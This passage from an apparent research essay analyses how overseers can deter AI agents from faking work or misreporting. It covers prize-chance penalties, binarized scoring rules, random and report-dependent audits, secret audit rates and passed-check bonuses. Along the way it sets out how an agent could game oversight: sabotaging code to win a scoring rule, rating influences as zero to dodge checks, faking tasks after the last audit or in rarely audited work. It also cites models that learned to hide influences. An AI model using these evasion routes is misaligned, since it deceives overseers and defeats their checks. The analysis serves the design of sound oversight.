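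The second assumption matters because paying in points makes no difference if the agent values points as if they were money and has the same attitude to risk over them. The overseer would still need a 41% chance of catching it.

### The cap on penalties

An agent's chance of the prize cannot fall below zero, so the largest possible penalty is the chance it already holds. If honest work earns B points and an undetected fake adds g, the catch probability has to exceed g / (B + g). For a gain of 10 points, this gives:

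| Points for honest work | Largest penalty | Catch probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 17% |
| 90 | 90 | 10% |

The table stops at 90 because a fake that adds 10 points then brings the agent's chance of the prize to 100%. If the overseer catches fewer than 10% of fakes, no arrangement can deter a 10-point gain, and an overseer who catches only 2% can deter only gains of less than 2 points. Becker's approach of auditing less often and raising fines to compensate therefore soon reaches a limit. Setting the chance for honest work near 100% makes the penalty as large as possible, but leaves little room to reward unusually good work.

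The cap also causes a problem when several tasks share one prize, because an agent that learns partway through that it has lost all its points has nothing more to lose. The overseer can avoid this by offering a separate prize for each task, or by keeping audit results secret until the work is finished.

False alarms do less harm with prize chances than with fines. If the overseer wrongly condemns honest work 2% of the time, every agent's chance of winning through honest work falls from 50% to 49%, and the catch probability needed to deter cheating rises from 16.7% to 18.3%. Under a fine of 40, the false alarms were as bad as a sure loss of 20.5 for the very risk-averse agent.

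An agent's attitude to risk still affects whether it accepts the work. If the prize is worth 20 units, a 50% chance of it is worth 7.6 to the risk-averse agent, 10 to the risk-neutral one and 12.4 to the risk-seeker. If each could earn a sure 9 units elsewhere, the risk-averse agent would turn the job down and the other two would take it.

### Asking an agent how likely its code is to be defective

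An overseer with limited time to inspect code wants to know how likely the agent thinks the code is to be defective. The usual way to reward an honest answer is the quadratic scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If the agent reports a probability r, it receives 1 − (1 − r)² units of money if the code turns out to be defective and 1 − r² if it is sound. A risk-neutral agent earns most on average by reporting what it believes.

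Other agents do not. Reporting 0.5 pays 0.75 in either case, which attracts an agent that dislikes risk. Suppose the agent believes there is a 30% chance of a defect. If its utility is the square root of money, it chooses r to maximise

0.3 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.7 × √(1 − r²),

and the best report is about 0.35. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens under a wide class of scoring rules: risk-averse agents move their reports towards one half, and more risk-averse agents move them further. Risk-seekers can err in the other direction. With utility equal to the square of money, the same calculation gives a best report of 0, so an agent that saw a 30% chance of a defect would declare its code certainly sound.

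The binarized scoring rule corrects this by turning the score into a chance of a prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, set it out in a general form, which they published in 2013. For the coding agent, it works like this:

1. The agent finishes the code and reports r, the probability that it is defective.
2. The overseer inspects the code and finds out whether it is defective.
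3. The overseer calculates the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the code is defective and r² if it is sound.
4. The overseer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, independently of the report and the code.
5. The agent wins the prize if its squared error is below the random number, and gets nothing otherwise.

A random number of this kind exceeds an error of 0.09 with probability 0.91, so the chance of winning is always 1 minus the squared error. If the agent believes that the chance of a defect is b, its overall chance of winning is

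b × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − b) × [1 − r²] = 1 − b(1 − b) − (r − b)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it vanishes when r equals b. Honesty therefore gives the best chance of the prize, and the attitude to risk plays no part. For a belief of 0.3, the chances are:

| Report | Wins if defective | Wins if sound | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 96% | 78% |
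| 0.3 | 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Hossain and Okui prove that the rule also works for agents that do not maximise expected utility, as long as those agents prefer stochastically dominant gambles. Under prospect theory, the agent must also not see losing the draw as a gain. The result could therefore fail if the loser receives a consolation prize.

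The rule can reward sabotage when the agent controls the thing it is reporting on. An honest agent that sees a 0.3 chance that its code is broken wins 79% of the time, but an agent that deliberately breaks its code and reports 1 wins every time. To remove this incentive, the overseer can toss a coin after the work is done to decide whether the prize depends on the report or simply goes to the agent if the code is sound. The honest agent then wins with probability 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 74.5%, and the saboteur with probability 50%. The added reward for sound code doesn't distort the report, because it is a chance of the same prize and does not depend on the reported probability r.

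Another difficulty is that the agent must combine its uncertain belief with the odds built into the rule. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, show that the rule is unreliable unless the agent does this, and recommend a price list instead. In row 1 of their list, the agent chooses between winning the prize if the code is defective and a 1% chance of the prize. In row 2 the alternative is a 2% chance, and so on up to 100%. The overseer then draws one row and carries out the agent's choice. An agent that thinks the code is 30% likely to be defective should switch at about row 30, and it only has to compare two simple chances in each row. The drawback is that the list gives a weaker incentive to be accurate. A report that is wrong by 10 percentage points lowers the agent's chance of the prize by 1 percentage point under the binarized rule and by half a point under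 the list.

### Experiments that favour the method

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and reported the probability of drawing a given colour, so the correct answer was known. Each student answered once under the binarized rule and once under the quadratic rule paid in money. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic one. More risk-averse students moved their reports towards 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as the theory predicts.

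In that experiment every student read about both rules, which may have hinted at what the researchers hoped to find. The analysis also left out about a tenth of the answers. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) repeated the experiment in *Replication* with 120 students in Melbourne, assigning each rule to a separate group and excluding nobody. For urns that were not evenly split, risk-averse students had an average error of 9 percentage points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic one. The errors of risk-neutral and risk-seeking students did not differ significantly between the rules, although only 17 students were risk-seeking.

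*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) used a task more like a real judgment. Students watched a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and estimated how many were red. One group could earn up to $50 directly, while the other earned points that raised their chance of winning a single $50 prize. The average error was 15.2 balls in the first group and 12.8 in the second, whose estimates were also further from 50. Each student made only one paid decision, so no other choices could influence it.

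These results suggest that paying in chances removes some of the distortion that risk aversion causes, but they show little about risk-seekers, the agents an overseer would most want the method to control.

### Experiments that count against it

The evidence for this method is worse when people choose between gambles than when they report their beliefs. *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, 1995; published 1999) compared a group paid in money with a group paid in lottery tickets. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap grew when participants could easily look up the average value of each option. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2013), however, reduced the experiment to its simplest form and found a significant shift towards risk neutrality.

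Oechssler and Sofianos found neither harm nor benefit from paying in chances of a prize. In Heidelberg, they gave 119 people Holt and Laury's price list and a second task with four lotteries. People earned tokens that each added one percentage point to their chance of winning €5. Everyone should have made the risk-neutral choice in both tasks. Only 17% did so on the price list, 34% in the second task and 10% in both. Choices on the price list were similar to those of 947 people whom the same laboratory had paid in money. One reason may be that mistakes cost little. Choosing the safest lottery in the second task lowered the chance of winning €5 by 6 percentage points, or 30 cents on average.

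The most serious challenge to the binarized scoring rule comes from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students the chance that the computer had picked a red urn, for example 3 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. All the students learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of an $8 prize. The groups differed in what else they knew about the payment:

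| What the students saw | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives made people less truthful. When the true chance was not 50%, most of the first group's false reports lay between the true figure and 50%. A fourth group started with no figures but learned its chances of winning after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 22% to 34%. Attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported, so this misreporting is a different problem from the one the rule was designed to solve.

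The figures on the screen can tempt students to report a chance closer to 50% than the one they believe. A student who knows that red has a chance of 80% can report 70% instead. This lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The 15-point gain looks worth the 5-point loss, but the urn is blue only a fifth of the time, so the overall chance of winning falls by one point. The calculator removed the pull towards 50%, which suggests that many students had trouble combining the chances. But when Danz and colleagues offered 162 other people the same pairs of chances as a plain choice, with no belief to report, most still did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance.

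*Replication Report* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the same data and confirmed the systematic bias. Healy and Kagel found far fewer false reports in their own experiment. Under the binarized rule, 97% of individuals gave the correct answer when it was 60%, and 85% did when it was 50%. Both answers are at or near 50%, where a pull towards 50% would change reports little, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Healy and Kagel also suspect that the layout of the Pittsburgh screens, where students clicked on a slider instead of typing a number, contributed to the false reports there.

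Healy and Kagel then tried a rule that rewards exaggeration, under which anybody who thinks an event more likely than not should report 100%. Even so, 90% of individuals truthfully reported 60%. Many people evidently answer honestly without working out what pays best, so accurate reports under the binarized rule are weak evidence that its incentives cause the accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which found larger errors under the binarized rule than when the researchers asked without offering an incentive.

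Reports that drift towards 50% harm an overseer most when the agent's true belief is close to 0% or 100%. Code that the agent believes is almost certainly broken looks only doubtful, and the overseer inspects sound code unnecessarily. The rule does little to prevent this, since reporting 89% instead of a true belief of 99% lowers the agent's chance of winning by just one percentage point.

### Telling a model the rule

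All of these experiments tested people, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. Combining chances requires calculating an average, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models increasingly do this when given textbook gambles. Such models may therefore handle a lottery payment better than the students in Pittsburgh did. But the models Wu and colleagues tested could reason about a bet on its own and then ignored the same payoffs while answering a question. A coding agent may also ignore its payoffs in the middle of a task.

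An overseer can spare the agent the calculation by stating the overall chances in the prompt, as 50% for honest work and 48% for faking. Zhang and colleagues' models followed an audit rule much more reliably when the prompt listed the expected payoffs. Widening the gap would also be wise, because a difference of two points may not sway an agent that switches gradually between options. Raising the catch probability to 0.4, for example, cuts the chance from faking to 36%.

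The overseer cannot list the overall chances for a probability report, because they depend on what the agent believes. Telling the agent truthfully that an accurate report gives it the best chance of the prize, and leaving out the table, worked best for people. A capable model may well work out the table for itself, and Danz and colleagues were uneasy about a payment rule that works only when nobody understands it. They suggest asking coarser questions with starker incentives. For example, the overseer could offer the agent either the prize if the code is defective or a 30% chance of the prize. An agent that thinks the code is 60% likely to be defective would give up 30 percentage points of its chance of the prize by choosing the second option, so a rough calculation is enough to choose correctly. The answer reveals only whether the agent's belief is above or below 30%, but that may be all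 the overseer needs to decide whether to inspect.

Danz and colleagues also propose two checks that an overseer could run on a model before relying on the rule. In the first, the overseer asks questions with known answers and compares the model's reports with and without the figures. If the figures make the reports less accurate, the incentives are discouraging honesty. In the second, the overseer offers the pairs of chances on their own and counts how often the model picks the best one. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods of asking for beliefs discourage truthful answers in practice.

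### Training a model under the rule

The case for a lottery is weaker in reinforcement learning, which already favours whatever scores higher on average over many attempts. If the prize is a reward of 1, the average reward equals the chance of winning. The overseer could therefore skip the final draw and give the chance itself as the reward, which leaves the average unchanged.

The draw only adds noise. When an agent whose code is defective 30% of the time honestly reports 0.3, its direct score is either 0.51 or 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Replacing the score with a win or a loss raises the standard deviation to 0.41, so the algorithm needs about five times as many attempts to estimate the average equally well. An overseer who trains a model to report its confidence should therefore normally use the quadratic score directly.

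One possible exception is a model that deliberately pursues its reward, like some of those in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. Such a model might have its own attitude to risk over the size of the reward. If the reward could take only two values, that attitude would not affect the model's choices, but the model would learn more slowly.

### When the agent cares about more than the prize

Everything so far assumes that the agent cares only about the prize when it chooses. In the running example, the whole gain from faking must therefore come as extra points from the overseer. The result no longer holds if there is an outside gain, because the agent may or may not win the prize and may or may not have the gain, which makes four possible outcomes instead of two.

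Suppose the prize is worth 100 units, and faking also frees computing time worth 10, which the agent keeps even if the overseer catches it. If the overseer catches faking with probability p, faking is worth 60 × (1 − p) + 10 to a risk-neutral agent. This is less than the 50 from honest work only if p is above one third, which is twice the threshold without the freed computing time.

For the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05, a 50% chance of the prize has a certainty equivalent of

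−ln(0.5 × e^(−5) + 0.5) / 0.05 = 13.7.

A sure gain adds its full amount to a CARA agent's certainty equivalent, so the chance of the prize that remains after faking must be worth less than 3.7, which corresponds to a 17% chance. Setting 0.6 × (1 − p) equal to 0.17 gives a catch probability of 71%. The same steps for the risk-seeker give 50%.

| Outside gain | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
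|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| 10 | 71% | 33% | 50% |

The cautious agent is the hardest to deter with chances of a prize, although it was the easiest to deter with fines. It sets little value on an uncertain prize, so a sure gain of 10 is worth most of what it could lose. If the outside gain exceeds 13.7, even catching every fake would not deter it. A bigger prize barely helps, because a 50% chance of an infinitely large prize would be worth only 13.9 to this agent. The overseer has to reduce the outside gain or offset it another way, such as with a bonus for work that passes a check.

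An outside stake also distorts probability reports. Suppose the prize is worth 20, and a defect would cost the agent 20 in some other way, for instance by losing it access to computing time. The risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05 then values the prize e times as much (about 2.7 times) when the code is defective as when it is sound, because it needs the compensation more. With a belief of 0.3, its best report under the binarized rule is

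0.3 × 2.718 / (0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7) = 0.54.

The risk-neutral agent still reports 0.30, and the risk-seeker reports 0.14. An overseer who sees a report of 0.54 cannot tell whether the agent expects a defect or wants insurance against one. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can avoid it unless the overseer knows the agent's full utility function. An overseer may therefore get a more reliable estimate from a second agent that neither gains nor loses from the state of the code.

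## Choosing at random which work to check

When an overseer cannot inspect all of an agent's work, the simplest way to choose which pieces to inspect is to draw them at random. Experimental economists have long used a similar method to pay people. In random-selection payment, a participant makes many decisions, then the experimenter draws one at random and bases the payment on that one alone. Friesen paid the students in the compliance experiment this way.

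*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) illustrates the method with a cheeseburger. The experimenter asks whether you would rather have the cheeseburger or $0.01, the cheeseburger or $0.02, and so on up to $20, then draws one question at random and gives you what you chose. Suppose the cheeseburger is worth $6 to you but you answer as if it were worth $4. If the question about $5 comes up, you get $5 instead of a cheeseburger you value more. If the question about $2 or $10 comes up, the lie makes no difference, so lying can leave you worse off but never better off.

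*Incentives in Experiments* (Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, 2018) turns this argument into a theorem. Random-selection payment is incentive compatible, meaning that participants do best by choosing what they prefer, as long as they never prefer a result that is worse in some draws and better in none. If an experimenter can assume nothing else about the participants, random-selection payment is essentially the only method that works. The theorem does not depend on the shape of participants' utility curves, so it covers both risk-averse and risk-seeking participants.

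Paying on every task is less reliable because it lets an agent hedge. In an example from Ohio State University, a person who hates risk might repeatedly choose a risky stock over a safe treasury bill, because the stocks together may form a fairly safe portfolio. Hedging could instead lead a coding agent to write a program it expects to fail. Suppose two of its programs depend on the same outside service, and it thinks the service is 60% likely to use date format A and 40% likely to use format B. If the overseer pays 10 for each program that works, guessing A twice gives a 60% chance of 20, which is worth 9.5 to the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05. Using A in one program and B in the other earns a sure 10, so the agent hedges. If the overseer pays 10 on one randomly drawn program, guessing A twice wins 60% of the time and hedging wins 50% of the time, so every agent guesses A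 twice.

The theorem's condition can fail when the tasks are themselves gambles. Buchak's Bob, who weights a chance p as p², prefers a sure 7 to an 80% chance of 10, which he values at 6.4. Suppose he has already earned 10 on another task, and a coin toss decides which of the two tasks the overseer pays for. The sure 7 is then worth 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.75 to him. The gamble gives him a 90% chance of 10 overall, which he values at 8.1, so he switches. Healy acknowledges this limit. Somebody who combines successive chances into one overall chance meets the condition only if they also maximise expected utility.

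The way questions are presented also matters. In an experiment Healy describes, people answered truthfully when each question had its own screen and the order was random, but not when all the questions were on one screen. The proposed explanation is that people see a list of choices as one large choice. An overseer could give an agent its tasks in separate conversations for the same reason.

### When the agent keeps what it gains

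Random selection makes the agent's attitude to risk irrelevant only if its whole payoff comes from the drawn task. An outside gain violates this condition because the agent keeps it whichever task the overseer draws.

Suppose the coding agent has 20 tasks and the overseer will check one. Each fake frees computing time worth 1, which the agent keeps, and the fine is 20 if the checked task turns out to be fake. An agent that fakes k tasks gains k and pays the fine with probability k/20, so its average payoff is

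k − (k/20) × 20 = 0

for any number of fakes. The certainty equivalents for agents with a coefficient of 0.05 are quite different:

| Fakes | Chance of the fine | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 25% | −2.1 | 0 | +1.6 |
| 12 | 60% | −2.2 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk-averse agent has no reason to fake any tasks, although faking all 20 would leave it no worse off, since it would gain 20 and be certain to pay a fine of 20. Raising the fine to 21 would make faking all 20 worse than faking none. If the risk-seeker fakes k tasks, its certainty equivalent is k + 20 × ln(1 − 0.632 × k/20). This peaks at k = 11.6, so it fakes 12 tasks, with a 40% chance of ending up with 12 and a 60% chance of ending up at −8.

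This risk-seeker would fake at least one task unless the fine were about 74 or more. An agent with a coefficient above 0.051 would fake a task however large the fine, because a 5% chance of a check is below its audit floor. Checking two tasks instead of one raises that limit on the coefficient to 0.105.

The overseer could instead check each task independently with a 5% chance, which also averages one check per 20 tasks. Each fake is then a separate gamble, and for CARA agents the certainty equivalents of separate gambles add up. The risk-seeker gains 0.36 from every fake, so it fakes all 20. Checking exactly one task restrains it because each extra fake makes the fine more likely, and the gamble appeals to it less as the fine nears certainty. Independent checks deter the risk-averse agent more, because they make faking everything as bad as a sure loss of 13, whereas under a single check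 faking everything leaves it no worse off than faking nothing.

### When to draw, and what the agent can tell

If the overseer checks a fixed number of tasks, it should choose them at random after the agent has finished all the work. Otherwise, an agent that notices the last check can safely fake every task after it. In the example with one check, an agent that works honestly until the check and then fakes the rest gains 9.5 on average and never pays a fine, so even a risk-averse agent has reason to do this. If the work never ends, the overseer can decide at random whether to check each task as it is finished, so that a check on one task doesn't change the chance of a check on the next.

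Work that the overseer will check must also look the same to the agent as work that the overseer won't check. Suppose the agent notices that tasks with extra logging are more likely to be checked. Ten tasks have extra logging and a 7.5% chance each of being checked, while the ten without extra logging have a 2.5% chance each. The overall rate is still one in 20, but faking the ten tasks without extra logging now brings an average net gain of 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5. A risk-neutral agent, which was indifferent before, now has a reason to fake them. Deterrence depends on the audit rate for the work the agent chooses to fake, so an overseer who quotes an average rate may overestimate deterrence.

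An overseer may have good reasons to check some work more often, for example because a fault in it would do more harm. The overseer then has to set a larger fine for faults in the work it checks less often, within the limits that apply to any fine.

### Audits that depend on what the agent reports

Agents can sometimes influence the audit rate. An overseer might ask an agent how likely its code is to be defective and inspect any code the agent rates as doubtful. If an inspection can only leave the agent worse off, the agent can avoid it by reporting that the code is sound.

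Zhang and colleagues analysed this problem for explanations. A model answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier changes or removes some of these parts, three times each, and records how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's rating and that frequency.

Suppose part of the input changes the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. Three trials can't come out at exactly 50%, so the penalty for even an honest rating averages 0.083 whenever the verifier checks it. If the chance of a check rises in proportion to the rating, a rating of 0 is never checked or penalized, so the agent does better by leaving the influence out than by reporting it. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the rating, the penalty for a rating of 0 averages 0.333 per check, and honesty is clearly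 better.

Zhang and colleagues also used data on five models' answers to 800 questions to simulate an agent that always chose the ratings with the highest expected score. The agent rated 37% of influences as 0 when checks depended on the ratings, but reported all of them truthfully when checks were independent of the ratings. Adding a bonus for each reported influence that the verifier checked made the agent exaggerate influences that did not exist. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen regardless of the report worked better, and restored truthful reporting to about 98% without extra checks.

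A 10% share is not always enough. By the paper's formula, if two parts of the input each change the answer half the time, more than 25% of the checks must be independent of the report before honest reporting does better than rating both parts as 0. The proof compares honesty only with leaving everything out, but in the simulations honesty also did better than partial distortions.

If the agent has outside gains from faking, an even larger share of inspections must be random. In the original running example, a fake gains the agent 10. Suppose the overseer inspects 30% of tasks but uses 90% of those inspections on code that the agent flags as doubtful. A fake that the agent calls sound then has only a 3% chance of being inspected, and deterring even a risk-neutral agent takes a fine of more than 323. To rely on a fine of 40, the overseer would have to inspect more than 20% of all tasks at random,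 in addition to any inspections of flagged code.

Real models exploited this weakness much less when the prompt did not list the expected payoffs, which is somewhat reassuring for an overseer who publishes a rule without numbers. But in a 20-round game with a running score, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro began early on to hide more influences when checks depended on their ratings. Feedback may therefore teach a model an incentive that it would not work out from a description, which matters because training consists almost entirely of feedback.

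### Grading a sample of outputs in training

A developer who lacks the resources to grade every output during training can grade a random fraction and scale up the scores to compensate. If the developer grades 5% of outputs, multiplies their scores by 20 and gives the others a reward of 0, an output that deserves a score of x receives 0.05 × 20x = x on average. The training algorithm raises the average reward, so this pushes the model in the same direction as grading everything would.

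The variance, however, grows sharply. If the developer grades a fraction s of outputs, the variance of the reward is

(average of x²) / s − (average of x)².

Suppose 80% of outputs deserve a score of 1 and the rest deserve 0. Grading everything gives a variance of 0.16, and grading 5% gives 0.8 / 0.05 − 0.64 = 15.36, which is 96 times as much. The algorithm therefore needs about 96 times as many outputs to estimate the average equally well. Since the developer grades one in 20 of them, random checking requires almost five times as many grades as grading everything.

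Most of this noise arises because a good output that nobody graded gets the same 0 as a bad one. The developer can remove it by giving ungraded outputs the usual average of 0.8, and graded ones 0.8 + 20 × (x − 0.8). Each output still receives its true score on average, but the variance falls to 3.2. This is still 20 times the variance when every output is graded, so the developer needs 20 times as many outputs. Since only one in 20 is graded, the total number of grades needed is the same.

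A model that deliberately pursues reward might also care how risky the reward is. A 5% chance of a reward of 20 is worth 0.64 to the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05 and 1.65 to the corresponding risk-seeker, while a certain reward of 1 is worth 1 to both. Scaling up the scores would then weaken the incentive for the risk-averse agent and strengthen it for the risk-seeker.

### Keeping the audit rate secret

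Tax authorities often keep their audit rules secret, hoping that uncertainty will make people more careful. Whether this works depends on people's attitude to ambiguity, which is how they treat unknown odds. This is different from their attitude to risk, which is how they treat gambles with known odds.

An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent to ambiguity. If it thinks its chance of being caught is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.4, it acts as if the chance were 0.2, because only the average matters to it. Snow and Warren (2005), in *Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, modelled taxpayers who are sensitive to ambiguity. When the audit rate becomes more uncertain, ambiguity-averse taxpayers evade less, because they act as if an audit were likelier than it is on average, and ambiguity-loving taxpayers do the opposite.

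In one version of the model, a person shifts the average catch probability by some multiple of the standard deviation. If the catch probability is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, its average is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.115. An agent that adds half the standard deviation acts as if the catch probability were 0.26, and one that subtracts half acts as if it were 0.14. Suppose an agent that fakes work gains 10 if it isn't caught and is fined 40 if it is. Faking is then worth −2.9 to the first agent and +2.9 to the second, even if both are otherwise risk-neutral, so keeping the catch probability secret deters the first and tempts the second.

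Studies of people disagree about whether aversion to ambiguity is more common than a liking for it. Snow and Warren cite two experiments with a 0.1% chance of loss. In the first, about three-quarters of participants were ambiguity-averse, 20% were neutral and 5% were ambiguity-loving; in the second, the shares were about two-thirds, 30% and 9%. But the curves that researchers have fitted to the average person in tests of prospect theory imply a liking for ambiguity when a loss is unlikely. Since a tax authority cannot tell which taxpayers dislike ambiguity and which like it, Snow and Warren doubt that secrecy is an effective policy. An overseer of AI agents could at least test each model by comparing its choices when the odds are stated with its choices when they are not.

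Hiding the rules can also change how much people cheat once they decide to cheat. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, had 170 students draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One winner per session received €15 for each point reported, though the report might be checked. Almost everyone drew a 2. Reporting it as a 4 carried a 20% chance of a penalty, and reporting it as a 6 carried a 40% chance. Only some students knew these rules.

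| Auditor and rules | Honest | Overstated moderately | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules known | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Human, rules hidden | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules known | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The differences in how many students cheated could be due to chance, but those who cheated told significantly bigger lies when they did not know the rules, especially to a machine. Attitudes to ambiguity may not be the reason, because hiding the rules also hid the fact that small lies were safer, which removed a reason to lie only a little. An overseer that punishes serious misbehaviour more heavily should therefore probably say so, even if it keeps the audit rate secret.

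Announcing the rate also has a drawback, since the models tested by Okamoto and colleagues often complied less when they read that an audit was unlikely. A possible compromise is to announce a minimum rate high enough to deter by itself and keep secret how far the true rate exceeds it. Even an agent that assumes the true rate is the minimum would then comply.

### Misbehaviour just after an audit

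Random audits can be less effective if people misunderstand randomness. In eight experiments, Mittone (2006, *Dynamic Behaviour in Tax Evasion*) found that compliance fell just after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought another shell was unlikely to land in the same place. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often attribute the effect to the same mistake, with people assuming that another audit is unlikely so soon after the last, although some people may instead be trying to win back what an audit cost them.

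Even a small shift in beliefs could matter. If a risk-neutral coding agent is indifferent to faking at a 20% catch probability, and it thinks a recent check has lowered that probability to 15.7%, faking becomes worth 10 − 50 × 0.157 = 2.15 to it. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) measured the same 4.3-point drop in people's beliefs. Participants faced a constant 10% chance of an audit, saw a reminder of it in every round and earned money for stating it accurately, but they still thought another audit was less likely just after they had had one.

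Kasper and Rablen divided 273 people in Vienna into three groups with different audit rules. The corrected figures below leave out cases where compliance could only rise or only fall, such as when someone had declared everything before the audit and so could only declare less.

| Who faced an audit | Change in compliance after an audit (percentage points) | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| A random 10%, rate known | −13.2 | +7.3 |
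| Chosen at random, rate only known to be between 5% and 15% | −2.8 | +13.8 |
| The 10% who declared the least | +19.2 | Not significantly different |

The correction turns the fall into a rise, which suggests that much of the bomb-crater effect comes from how researchers measure it. Kasper and Alm (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?* They found that people who had declared all their income declared less afterwards, whether or not they had been audited. The mistaken belief does seem to be real, because it remained after Kasper and Rablen's correction, though it shrank to 2.6 points.

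The uncertain rate may have softened the fall, because someone who knows only that the rate is between 5% and 15% should raise their estimate of it after an audit, which partly offsets the mistake. An AI agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier audits cannot make the mistake. If an agent does remember them, the overseer can compare its behaviour after checked and unchecked tasks, with the same correction. But if the overseer checks a fixed number of tasks per batch and announces each check, the agent is right to lower its estimate after a check, because the remaining tasks are safer to fake.

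Compliance rose most in the group where audits depended on the report, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But in Vienna, declaring too little made an audit more likely, so people could avoid audits by being honest. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, leaving out an influence made a check less likely, which discouraged honesty. An overseer who uses reports to decide what to check should therefore focus on those that list too few problems. This is harder than in Vienna, where everybody in a round had the same income and a low declaration proved evasion, because a coding agent that reports no defects may simply have written good code.

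## Adding a bonus for work that passes a check

Paying an agent in chances of a prize, or for one task drawn at random, makes its attitude to risk irrelevant only if its whole payoff comes from the overseer, which isn't the case when faking work also brings it an outside gain. One remedy is a passed-check bonus, which the overseer pays only when it audits a piece of work and finds nothing wrong.

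We assume that audits never make mistakes, so the catch probability p equals the audit rate. An agent that works honestly earns the bonus B with probability p and 0 otherwise. An agent that fakes the work gains g with probability 1 − p and ends up at −f with probability p. As before, −f is the agent's net outcome when caught. If it keeps a gain of 10 even when caught, the overseer has to impose a penalty of 40 to leave it at −30.

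### Why neither a penalty nor a bonus is enough

The table uses the running example (a catch probability of 0.2 and a gain of 10) and CARA agents with a coefficient of 0.05. Each cell gives the certainty equivalent of honest work, then that of faking.

| Scheme | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 30 only | 0 and −6.5 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 6.2 |
| Bonus of 40 only | 3.8 and 7.6 | 8 and 8 | 16.5 and 8.4 |
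| Both | 3.8 and −6.5 | 8 and 2 | 16.5 and 6.2 |

The risk-seeker fakes if there is only a penalty, and a larger penalty would not help because the catch probability of 0.2 is below its audit floor. The risk-averse agent fakes if there is only a bonus, because it puts little value on a one-in-five chance of 40. Even an infinite bonus would be worth only −ln(0.8) / 0.05 = 4.5 to this agent, less than the 7.6 it gets from faking. A bonus alone can deter it only if the catch probability is above 28%. Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs not to rebel avoids this problem because the payment for cooperating is certain.

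With both the penalty and the bonus, all three agents work honestly. The penalty deters the cautious agent from faking, and the bonus makes honest work a better gamble than faking for the risk-seeking agent.

### Covering every risk-averse and every risk-seeking agent

The same combination works far beyond the CARA family. An agent that has no use for anything above some level t can have a utility curve that rises in a straight line up to t and is flat afterwards. Adding such curves together can produce any curve that bends downwards, so if honest work is at least as good for all of these agents, it is at least as good for every risk-averse agent.

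If t is between 0 and g, and the bonus is at least g, honest work is worth p × t to the simple agent and faking is worth (1 − p) × t − p × f. The advantage of faking is therefore

(1 − 2p) × t − p × f.

While p is below one half, this grows with t until t reaches g. Beyond that point only the bonus can give the agent more, so faking gains nothing further. The most tempted agent is the one with t = g, and it works honestly if

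f ≥ g × (1 − 2p) / p.

For risk-seekers, the simple curves are flat up to t and rise in a straight line afterwards. The most tempted agent has t = 0, which means that it ignores losses altogether. Honest work is worth p × B to it and faking is worth (1 − p) × g, so it works honestly if

B ≥ g × (1 − p) / p.

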